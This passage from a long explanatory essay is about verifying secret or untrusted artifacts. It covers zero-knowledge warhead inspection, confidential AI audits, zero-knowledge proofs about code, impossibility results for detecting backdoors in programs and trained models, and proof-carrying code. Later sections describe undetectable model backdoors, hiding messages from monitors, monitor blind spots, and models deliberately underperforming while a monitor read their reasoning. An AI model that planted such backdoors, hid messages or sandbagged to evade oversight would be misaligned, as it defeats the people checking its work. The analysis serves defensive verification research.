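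In a related scheme, the "auditor in a box", both parties sign a plan that fixes the questions, the program and the permitted output, and an open model carries out the plan inside an enclave. To make rehearsed deception harder, the plan can list several models and let the system choose one at random. A prototype runs example plans from start to finish, but its demonstration lets anyone log in as either party, and no determined opponent has tested it yet. The scheme can prove only that the agreed check ran on the data supplied, so an auditor would still have to find out whether the company was doing something else on other machines.

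*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to treaties between states. The inspected state's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for the code, data and models it uses, which is a short string that reveals nothing about the material but lets others check later that nobody has replaced it. The state then encrypts the material and sends it to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check it against the commitment, run the other state's secret tests and release only the results. The material could also stay locked under two keys, one from each side, until the tests are over, so that a developer could not use a new model before it passed.

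The tests might hide a payload too. A state could write a test that it says measures a model's skill with dangerous biology but that extracts other information about the model. Baker and colleagues answer that a test that outputs only pass or fail can extract little, and that the program running it can limit what it reads. Harack and colleagues call for "meta-evaluations", which would check that a private test does what its author declares and nothing else. They concede that such checks may never be perfect.

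The whole plan depends on the hardware. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so hidden circuits, which a later section discusses, could go undetected. They also note that Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. They propose using simpler devices attached to network cables instead, which both sides could inspect or build together. These devices need further research, and the neutral data centre is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. They still expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the technology.

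Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans have had no known major failures. Weaker predecessors did fail, most seriously when inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the rules because Iraq's weapons programme had nearly succeeded. Baker concludes that, with preparation, states could reduce the problems of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear negotiators managed. They would need affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them, and they should set up a limited inspection system early so that they can expand it when the political will arises.

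Baker's study is historical and tests no equipment. Much of the record it draws on comes from counting missiles, measuring them with tape measures, sealing containers and watching from satellites. Both sides could understand these methods without having to trust a sealed computer. The record is therefore better evidence that states can verify where AI chips are than that they can agree on a device to inspect a secret model.

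## Zero-knowledge comparison with a reference item

An information barrier records a warhead's secrets and must then hide them from the inspector. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secrets at all. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* describes an inspection in which the inspector may examine every reading, because the readings from a genuine warhead contain no secrets.

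A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Most proofs also reveal why the statement is true. For example, the natural way to prove that a number is not prime is to write down its factors. In its basic form, a zero-knowledge proof is a conversation in which the verifier makes random choices that the prover cannot predict.

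### Counting marbles

Glaser and colleagues explain the method with marbles. Alice has two bags that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the two buckets in each pair match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too, though he doesn't know how many marbles it holds. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. Bob counts both and accepts the proof if the totals are equal.

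If one bag held five more marbles than the other, Alice would need a pair of buckets that differed by five the other way. She could prepare one such pair, but Bob would leave it until last only one time in ten. With a hundred pairs, her chance would fall to one in a hundred.

Bob learns almost nothing about the number of marbles. Suppose each bag holds at most 100 marbles and Alice draws her random numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Every total from 101 to 1,000,000 is equally likely, whatever the bags hold. A total outside that range would give Bob a hint, but he will see one only once in 10,000 times.

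In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser define this property for physical objects. A proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if the verifier's observations follow the same probability distribution for any two secrets for which the prover's claim is true. It is statistically zero-knowledge if the two distributions are too close to tell apart, as they are with the marbles. The definition protects only provers who follow the rules, so a prover who cheats may give away the secret.

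### From marbles to neutrons

In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of marbles. The host puts an item between a neutron source and a grid of detectors. The neutrons that get through form an image of the item's interior, much like an X-ray. That image would reveal the design, so the host has to disguise it in advance.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, propose detectors with no electronics that anyone could tamper with. Each one is a tube of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron that interacts with a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay in the gel, so the host can put some there before the inspection. The host chooses the number for each detector so that

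N_pre + N_exp = N_max,

where N_pre is the preload, N_exp is the count that a genuine item should add, and N_max is the count that the detector would record with nothing in the beam. Both sides know N_max. If it is 1,000 and a thick part of the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles, the host preloads 600. Together the preloads form a negative of the warhead's image, so they are as secret as the design. A genuine item leaves about 1,000 bubbles in every detector.

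The inspector first picks a reference item at random from a site with deployed weapons, then announces the angles and detector positions to be used. The host prepares the detectors and covers them so that nobody can read the preloads. The inspector decides which detectors go with the reference item and which with the item under inspection only after the host has done this. This makes cheating risky, because detectors prepared to make a fake look flat would show a pattern if the inspector used them on the reference item. With one fake and one reference item, the host has an even chance of getting the right match.

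The random noise must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If the host makes the preload with a neutron source, the variances of 600 and 400 add to 1,000, the same as for an empty beam. If the host instead preloaded exactly 600 bubbles every time, the variance of the total would be only 400, and an inspector who saw enough totals could work out the secret from their spread.

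An inspector could generate such flat, noisy counts without access to the item, so seeing them reveals nothing about the design. The measurement is still useful because a fake would probably produce different counts. Glaser and colleagues simulated a test object in which lead had replaced tungsten. When they set the test to reject 5 percent of genuine items, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to miss fewer than 1 percent of the fakes.

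### The experiment with metal cubes

Sébastien Philippe and his colleagues at Princeton published the first physical demonstration in 2016. They used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood as a stand-in for a warhead. They placed seven bubble detectors behind it and used a beam of 14 MeV neutrons, which penetrate metal well. Each detector had to stay below about 120 bubbles, because too many bubbles would overlap in photographs. The team therefore repeated each four-minute measurement ten times and added the counts, for an expected total of 1,191 in each detector.

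They tested one item identical to the reference item and four altered ones. For each item, they combined the seven detectors' deviations from a flat result into one statistic, which averages 7 for a genuine item. P is the probability that a genuine item would deviate at least as much by chance.

| Item | Change from the reference item | Statistic | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | None | 6.60 | 0.474 |
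| Fake 1 | Cubes swapped from left to right | 453.35 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Fake 2 | One steel cube added | 132.72 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Fake 3 | One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Fake 4 | One aluminium cube in place of a steel one | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The genuine item looked flat, and the first three fakes were obvious. The fourth is borderline, because the parties would reject it if they set the limit for P at 0.05 but accept it at 0.01. The 0.05 limit catches more fakes but also rejects one genuine item in twenty, so testing ten genuine items would carry a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

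Measuring long enough to double every count would raise the expected statistic for the fourth fake to roughly 29, which a genuine item would reach less than once in 5,000 measurements. The experiment shows that preloading works and that the noise behaves as the theory predicts. But it used only one angle and one neutron energy, and the cubes contained no nuclear material, so the team still has to show that the method catches realistic changes to a warhead.

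### How often a cheat escapes

Suppose the host presents n items, including a genuine reference item and s fakes, along with n sets of preloaded detectors. The host does best to prepare s sets that suit the fakes and hope that the inspector happens to pair them with the fakes. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s of the n sets for the fakes, and only one of them gives the host this match. The host's chance of success is therefore 1/C(n, s), which is greatest when s is 1 or n − 1, where it equals 1/n.

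If the match fails, which happens with probability 1 − 1/n, at least one item gets the wrong detectors. The host then escapes only if the measurement misses the difference, which has a probability of at most β. The total probability of escape is at most

1/n + (1 − 1/n)β.

With n = 10 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, the figure in the first section. The host runs the same risk with nine fakes as with one, so a host that decided to cheat might as well replace all nine. A second round, with new detectors and new random choices, would reduce the chance of escaping detection in both rounds to about 0.036.

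### A method that identifies isotopes

Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that 14 MeV neutrons cause fission in uranium-235, the isotope weapons need, about as readily as in the much more common uranium-238. The two isotopes would differ in how many further neutrons they produce, but the team thought inspectors might also need a lower-energy beam.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, also from 2016, describes a method that determines an item's shape and isotopes at the same time. It protects this information with a physical version of a cryptographic hash, a transformation that is easy to carry out and practically impossible to reverse. Identical items should give matching results without revealing the design. Like the bubble detectors, the hash needs no electronics or software. The paper concludes that the system could reject fakes and clear genuine warheads with reasonably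 short measurements.

### The Sandia panel's objections

In September 2014, specialists in cryptography, arms control and radiation detection met at Sandia to examine the neutron protocol. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records their objections. The most basic is that the protocol shows only that the items are alike, and they could all be empty containers. The panel saw no way to solve this without a reference item that the inspector already trusts, and someone would have to guard that item between inspections.

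Glaser and colleagues, like Kane and colleagues before them, rely on taking the reference item from a deployed weapon. The panel replied that a host might have installed a fake in advance to serve as the reference. It suggested picking several warheads from a large missile field and showing that they all match. If one missile in ten carried a fake, three random picks would all be fakes only about one time in a thousand, and a mixture of fakes and real warheads would probably fail the comparison. This makes the deception harder, but the inspector must still assume that most deployed warheads are real.

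Repetition is a more practical problem. A host who cheats in a comparison of two items has an even chance of escaping detection each time, so an inspector who wants 99 percent confidence needs seven comparisons. A computer can repeat a cryptographic exchange thousands of times, but a single neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and the panel doubted that inspectors could make more than a few tens per item. Philippe and colleagues answer that inspectors can test many items together. To compare 25 items with a reference item, the host prepares 26 negatives and the inspector assigns them at random. If the measurement always reveals a mismatch, the inspector catches a single fake with 96 percent probability in one round, because the fake gets the right negative only one time in 26.

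The panel also worried that honest mistakes could reveal information about the item. If the item is slightly to one side of its expected position, the edges of its parts show up as bands of high and low counts. If the neutron source stops too soon, part of the negative remains visible, and if it never starts, the inspector sees the whole negative. Errors too small to notice in one measurement could add up over many. A genuine item that fails through random noise alone reveals nothing, but nobody can immediately tell whether noise or misalignment caused the failure.

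Glaser and colleagues suggest that the host could shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector would still see whether the counts were too high or too low, but not where. Philippe and colleagues add that the host could first commit to the results, so that they can't change, and then check them for mistakes before releasing them. The panel had considered a similar step and warned that the inspector's random choice is less useful if the host may withhold results. This disagreement remains open, because a host allowed to withhold embarrassing mistakes could also withhold evidence of cheating.

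The panel also asked how the inspector would know that a real measurement had taken place. It proposed testing an object known to be fake, but a fake leaves a pattern that would reveal part of the negative. In the 2016 protocol, both parties instead monitor the neutron source with their own equipment, and the inspector can re-expose some of the detectors afterwards to confirm that they work.

Despite these objections, the panel thought the inspector's last-minute choice would be valuable with any kind of detector. It would make authenticating each piece of equipment less important.

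### Proving something about a secret program

The same kind of random choice protects digital secrets. Marleau and colleagues give the example of Alice, who claims to know the two prime factors of a large number N. Finding square roots modulo N, where only the remainder after dividing by N counts, is easy with the factors and extremely hard without them. Bob picks a number, squares it and sends her the result, X. Alice picks a random number R and sends back R² and XR². Bob may ask for the square root of either one, but not both. Each answer alone looks random. Someone who did not know the factors could prepare for one of the questions but not both, and would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

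Such an exchange convinces only Bob. Anyone else who reads a record of it might suspect that he and Alice made it up together. The Sandia panel noted that other states would also want assurance about a warhead inspection. For digital proofs, cryptographers can replace Bob's choices with numbers that are computed from the prover's own data but that the prover cannot easily control. One result is the zkSNARK, a short proof that anyone can check without talking to the prover.

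The supplier of the invoice library could use a zero-knowledge proof to protect its source code. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, which makes zkSNARKs for proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The statement is public but the proof stays secret, which matters because a proof that a program is safe may reveal much of how the program works. Given 4.5 minutes per theorem, zkPi handled 57.9 percent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 percent of those in mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

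zkPi does not support all of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, got around this by running an existing checker for the full language inside a program that produces zero-knowledge proofs of whatever it computes. They needed 15 to 19 minutes to prove each of three elementary facts, such as n + 0 = 0 + n. Verifying the result took about 0.3 seconds, while Lean itself checked the original proofs in under 3 milliseconds. The supplier would pay this cost only to keep the secret, since a buyer who could see the proof would simply run Lean.

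The statement also has to identify the program, because "There is a program that adds up invoices and never opens a network connection" is true whatever the supplier delivers. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) therefore links the proof to a cryptographic commitment, so that it applies to one particular system. The method proves that a secret system meets a public specification at every step, however long it runs. Within two hours, the general version handled systems with about 4,000 possible states, and a version for programs written in a restricted form handled about two million. That was enough for a simple communication protocol, but most software has far more states. The buyer would also have to confirm that the delivered program is the one the supplier committed to.

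### What the statement leaves out

A zero-knowledge proof protects the prover's secret, but it establishes only the statement being proved. If the supplier proves that the invoice library never opens a network connection, the library may still delete files or write passwords to a shared folder. An ordinary proof of the same statement would leave the same gap, but a buyer who could read the code might notice the suspicious lines. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by hiding the code. An AI system that wrote both the library and the statement could choose a statement that is true even though the library contains a payload.

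A more detailed statement closes some gaps but may reveal the secret. Berrang and colleagues note that a specification could describe a system so fully that anyone could reconstruct the system from it. They leave users to choose a specification that does not reveal too much, and consider how to do this systematically an open problem.

In March 2026, Google researchers warned that they had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer resources than earlier methods. They used a zero-knowledge proof to support the warning without publishing instructions. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), they proved that they have a circuit of a certain size that correctly performs one key calculation "on most inputs". Their evidence is that the secret circuit passed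 a test on about 9,000 random inputs, which a program derived from the circuit itself.

That is enough for their purpose, because the attack works even if the circuit sometimes makes mistakes, but it would not rule out a backdoor triggered by a single input. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes passing a similar test with 9,024 inputs as "finite-sample evidence". It adds that a designer can change the test inputs by adding operations that do nothing, and can therefore search for a favourable set.

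The software that checks the statement must also be correct. Keegan Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, found errors in Google's published code that let it accept invalid circuits. Wang and colleagues recount that Trail of Bits used these errors to produce a valid proof that it had a method even better than Google's, when it had no such method. Google fixed the errors. The method also did not stay secret for long. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that a researcher in France built similar circuits within about two months, using ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, now thinks that researchers should publish such results openly.

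A proposal for tracking warheads leaves a different gap between what is proved and what is physically true. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" for each weapon. Whenever a state moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it adds a commitment to the weapon's record. A zkSNARK proves that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead has not gone to a forbidden place, without revealing where it is. The other side can later ask to see selected entries, and the chain of commitments prevents the owner from rewriting them. The commitments combine American and Russian hash functions so that neither country has to rely on the other's standard alone.

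The zkSNARK shows that the records obey the rules, but it can't show that they are true. A warhead that was never entered in the database has no passport, and every proof about the remaining records would still be valid. Perry and Zhukov argue that both states have good reasons to keep accurate databases, because a state with false records might lose track of its weapons, and foreign satellites or intelligence services might spot the discrepancy. These incentives are plausible, but the cryptography doesn't enforce them, and a treaty would still need inspections to compare records with actual warheads.

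### What could serve as a reference item for a new design?

States build many warheads to the same design, so inspectors can compare one with another. But a buyer who asks an AI system for a new protein or program has no genuine copy to use as a reference item.

The buyer can compute a digest of the invoice library and confirm that it matches everyone else's, which guards against tampering with a single delivery. But if the original contains a payload, every copy contains it too and the digests still match, just as identical empty containers would match if an inspector compared them.

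Long use is also weaker evidence that a reference item can be trusted when the item is software rather than a warhead, because a library with a backdoor can still work well for years, while a dummy warhead would be useless to its owner.

An earlier version of the library could serve as a reference item if the buyer had an independent reason to trust it. Comparing the two versions would confirm which parts had not changed and leave the new parts to check. This helps with a small update, but even a small change can alter how the old code behaves. If the design is wholly new, the buyer has to compare it with a description of what it should do, which someone must write. A payload can still hide in any behaviour the description fails to exclude.

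## Why no general test for hidden payloads can exist

A buyer with no reference item can't turn to a universal scanner, because no scanner can correctly report for every program whether it hides a payload. The proof dates from 1953, and later theorems rule out similar scanners for trained models and hidden messages. Each theorem rests on assumptions, and a verifier can still make progress where those assumptions don't hold.

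### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each input and on which inputs it runs forever. A property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. According to the theorem, no algorithm can check every program for such a property and always stop with the right answer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, anyone can check whether a program is shorter than 100 lines.

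The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. (If one could, a program could run the algorithm on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted.) Suppose a perfect scanner for undeclared network connections existed, and count such connections as part of a program's output. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program that runs M on w and then opens a connection. The new program opens a connection only if M stops, so the scanner would tell us whether M stops, which no algorithm can do for every M. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property of a program's output.

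*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an elementary example. A program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproved in November 2026. It passed every trial run, up to a million steps, but certifying it would have required proving the conjecture.

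If a rule forbids an action, a checker can confirm that a program breaks the rule by running the program until it takes that action. Pérez-Acle shows that other rules lack even this one-sided test. In the table, "yes" means some procedure eventually confirms every such case and never confirms a false one.

| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can a checker confirm every compliant program? |
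|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever secret the program holds | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any rule that covers only the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but sometimes only by running for about T steps |

Leaks are harder to confirm than forbidden actions. A program may publish one more line when run with one secret than when run with another, and an observer who sees the extra line can't tell whether the other run has finished or is just slow.

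Adding more rules cannot make a test recognize every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that any correct set of rules n bits long fails to certify some safe program whose length is at most n bits plus a fixed constant.

The theorem still matters in practice, even though real computers have limited memory and real buyers have limited time. As the last row of the table shows, an always-correct checker has no general shortcut that beats running the program. Gumbau Mezquita reports a proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to build only AI systems that are guaranteed to stop, since a checker could in principle examine such a system exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this is possible for a single fixed system, but replies that the work can be infeasible and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. A certificate for the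 invoice library would likewise cover only the version that was checked, not the next update.

### The odds of finding a trigger by testing

Testing gives up certainty in the hope of a good chance of finding the payload. Against a well-chosen trigger the chance is tiny. Suppose the trigger is a k-bit value picked uniformly at random, and the tester sees only how the program responds to each value. After q tests the tester has covered at most q of the 2ᵏ equally likely values, so

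P(trigger found) ≤ q / 2ᵏ.

A trillion tests have a 10¹² / 2⁶⁴ chance, or about 5 in 100 million, of finding the 64-bit trigger from the first section. Each extra bit in the trigger halves that chance. Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help, because each test that passes rules out only one value.

The bound does not apply to someone reading the source code, who may notice a comparison with an unexplained number. It also assumes that the trigger is random. A trigger the attacker picked for convenience, such as a date, is much easier to find.

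### Backdoors in trained models

Reading helps less with a trained model, which consists mostly of numerical weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own records, but a dishonest company might keep a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application.

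They prove two theorems about whether the bank could notice. The first covers every training method but assumes the bank can only query the model. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography depends), every training method has a dishonest counterpart whose models no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the key, the bank could not feasibly find even one input on which the model's answer differs from that of the honest original.

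The other theorem applies even if the bank has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. For one type, no efficient test can tell whether the model has a backdoor, assuming that some lattice problems are hard to solve. Newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard.

This second theorem does not directly apply to large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Still, the theorem shows that proof of correct training is not enough to rule out a backdoor. The dishonest company can run exactly the training method the bank prescribed, on the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. A bank that demands such proof must therefore also supply those numbers or find out where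 they came from.

### Filters

A buyer who can't clear the model may not be able to rely on a filter to catch its harmful outputs either. A scanner that receives a request and the resulting artifact, then accepts or rejects the artifact, is one such filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every language model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take moments to make but a set amount of computation to solve.

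The theorem allows the measure of harm to be chosen to suit the model, and neither the model nor the filter has direct access to that measure. It therefore shows that some kinds of harm will escape every efficient filter, but not that a rule the buyer fixes beforehand will fail. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model, but somebody would then have to make sure that the filter itself was trustworthy. They also show that letting the filter rewrite prompts, like an active warden, fails against some models if watermarks exist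 that can survive the same edits.

They concede that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but answer that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through Ethereum contracts, in which the thieves used a flaw that had looked purely theoretical. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, though we can't tell from one theft how often such weaknesses become real.

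### Hidden messages

A message for an outsider doesn't have to do anything when the buyer runs the artifact, so the buyer can only look for signs of it in the artifact itself. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a choice between two explanations of what the warden reads. Let P_C be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and P_S that of messages with something hidden in them. Cachin measures how far apart they are by their relative entropy,

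D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. As in the first section, let α be the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed payloads. Whatever rule the warden uses,

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(P_C‖P_S).

If the distributions are equal, the right side is zero, so the left side must also be zero, which requires 1 − β = α. The warden then flags hidden messages exactly as often as ordinary ones, which is no better than guessing at random. This bound doesn't assume that any problem is computationally hard, and more computing power cannot overcome it. Wang and Moulin take their definition of perfect security from it.

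A sender who hides messages slightly imperfectly runs a greater risk of detection with each letter. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2⁻ᴰ, where D is the relative entropy, in bits, between the distributions of innocent letters and letters with hidden messages. If D is 0.1 for one letter, this minimum is 93 percent. Relative entropy adds up across independent letters, so after 100 of them D is 10 and the minimum falls to about one in a thousand.

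Cachin warns that all this depends on an accurate model of ordinary messages. If ordinary messages were random bits, a perfectly encrypted message would be undetectable, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. For AI output, P_C, the distribution of ordinary messages, is hard to estimate because there is no agreed sample of harmless output.

### What a monitor cannot see

Cachin's warden can tell any two messages apart, but a real monitor can't always do so. For example, a monitor that keeps only a suspicion score for each text can't distinguish texts with the same score. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory on this observation. In this theory, the monitor divides all possible outputs into cells of outputs it can't tell apart. An encoding is a rule that replaces ordinary outputs with others that carry a message.

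Mahran proves that the monitor cannot detect an encoding if and only if the encoding leaves the frequency of every cell unchanged. This is Cachin's condition of equal distributions, applied to what the monitor can observe. An encoding might meet this condition for one distribution of ordinary outputs but not for another. To stay hidden for every distribution, it must never move an output from one cell to another.

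A second monitor adds information only if it can distinguish some pair of outputs that the first can't, so one with similar blind spots adds little. The theory gives evaluators a reason to prefer evidence that the model can't influence, such as a system log it has no permission to write to. If the model controls only one of the sources and the evaluator compares them all, the model can hide only the differences that every other source misses. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't add an independent source if the explanation is in text it already controls.

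Looking inside the model has a similar limit. Researchers use probes, small tools that read a model's internal activity, to find out what the model distinguishes. A probe that finds a distinction proves that the model makes it. If the probe gives the same reading for two internal states, the model may still treat them differently. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but can't show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates.

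These results describe the best possible concealment but not how hard it is to achieve. To imitate a weaker model perfectly, for instance, a model would have to know how the weaker model behaves. In tests Mahran cites, a monitor read the reasoning of models that were deliberately underperforming. It approved 2 to 6 percent of their successful attempts to underperform when the models didn't know about the monitor and 16 to 36 percent when they did, so it caught most attempts even when the models knew.

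### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

One example is a program that should add numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results, in which u cancels out. All three steps are correct at least 55 percent of the time. Without knowing which inputs give wrong answers, the user can repeat this with many random values of u and take the most common result, which will almost certainly be right even if the program gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

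For trained models, the method produces essentially the same answers whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can check on a random sample. The correct answers must also lie close to a known kind of function. The buyer generally has to take this on trust, and the guarantee fails if it is false. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees, all for inputs spread uniformly over their range.

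The method also loses accuracy, so in its basic version for linear functions with 100 input numbers, the original model must be 2,000 times as accurate on most inputs as the cleaned answers will be. A library of code and the correct output of a language model probably don't fit any of these kinds of function. For now, the method is mainly evidence that some undetectable payloads can be removed.

### Rejecting whatever nobody can prove clean

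Rice's theorem rules out a scanner that is right about every program. A verifier who is willing to reject some clean programs can avoid the problem. For example, the buyer could accept an invoice library only if it is written in a language with no command for opening a network connection. No accepted library could then open one, but the buyer would also reject many harmless libraries. Proof checking and restricted file formats, which later sections describe, work on the same principle.

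According to Pérez-Acle, such a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It may reject anything in between. The verifier therefore keeps soundness but gives up some completeness, in the first section's terms. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause trouble. This suggests that an honest author could often satisfy a strict verifier, although random programs are a poor guide to the programs people want.

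Rejecting AI-written software may do less harm than rejecting other goods, because the AI can rewrite a rejected program until it passes. But allowing repeated attempts is safe only if the check never accepts a program with a payload. Suppose a scanner misses one payload in a thousand, and a dishonest author submits a thousand different versions of a program, each with a payload. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent.

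AI safety researchers have argued over whether this rule would be enough for machines designed by an AI far more intelligent than people. One side says that a fast, foolproof way to vet blueprints would let people trust such a design without trusting the designer, but that no such method exists. The other side replies that people don't need a method that works on every blueprint, because they could accept only designs that are simple enough to understand fully or that belong to a familiar type with a known check.

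People on the first side doubt that any design simple enough for people to verify would be powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe caused by a less careful AI project. They expect to have at most a few years to prevent one. They also expect a hostile designer to put all its skill into misleading the people who check its work, and they think a project has already failed if its AI is hostile.

The theorems support the first side only in ruling out a check that works for all blueprints. They don't count against the rule of refusal, and the remaining disagreement is about whether the designs that pass would be worth having. For an invoice library they very likely would be, since adding up invoices is simple and the buyer can wait for a version that passes. The first side's doubt is much harder to answer for a machine that has to work better than anything people understand.

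## Machine-checked proofs about AI-written code

A buyer who accepts only programs proven clean doesn't have to find the proofs. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that a program's author deliver a proof with it, an approach they called proof-carrying code. The buyer can accept a program from a stranger, even a hostile one, because the buyer relies only on a small program that checks proofs.

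### How proof-carrying code works

The buyer first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the 100 memory cells set aside for it. The author writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy and delivers both. The buyer's software then goes through the program instruction by instruction and works out a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. If an instruction reads cell number i, the formula includes the condition

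0 ≤ i < 100

for every run that reaches that instruction. The condition holds if, for instance, the program always tests i first and skips the instruction when i is out of range. Finally, the checker confirms that each step of the author's proof follows from earlier steps by a rule of logic, and that the proof ends with the formula.

Loops take more work because they can repeat any number of times. The author has to supply an invariant, a fact that holds before the loop starts and after each pass. An invariant can take ingenuity to find but is routine to check.

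The buyer's software derives the formula from the delivered program, so the author can't substitute a proof about a different program. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the formula changes, and the old proof fails unless the altered program is also safe. The checker rejects even a safe program if it comes without a valid proof, so it doesn't need to decide whether every possible program is safe, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

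Necula and Lee tried the idea on packet filters, small programs that tell an operating system which network messages to pass on. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further safety checks. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

Language models have made proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that they suit this task because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. A buyer who suspects the model of planting a payload can still rely on the checker, because the model's intentions don't affect whether a proof is valid.

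### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second, eight hours a day. By comparison, the 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls a landmark, took about 60,000 lines of Rocq, a similar language.

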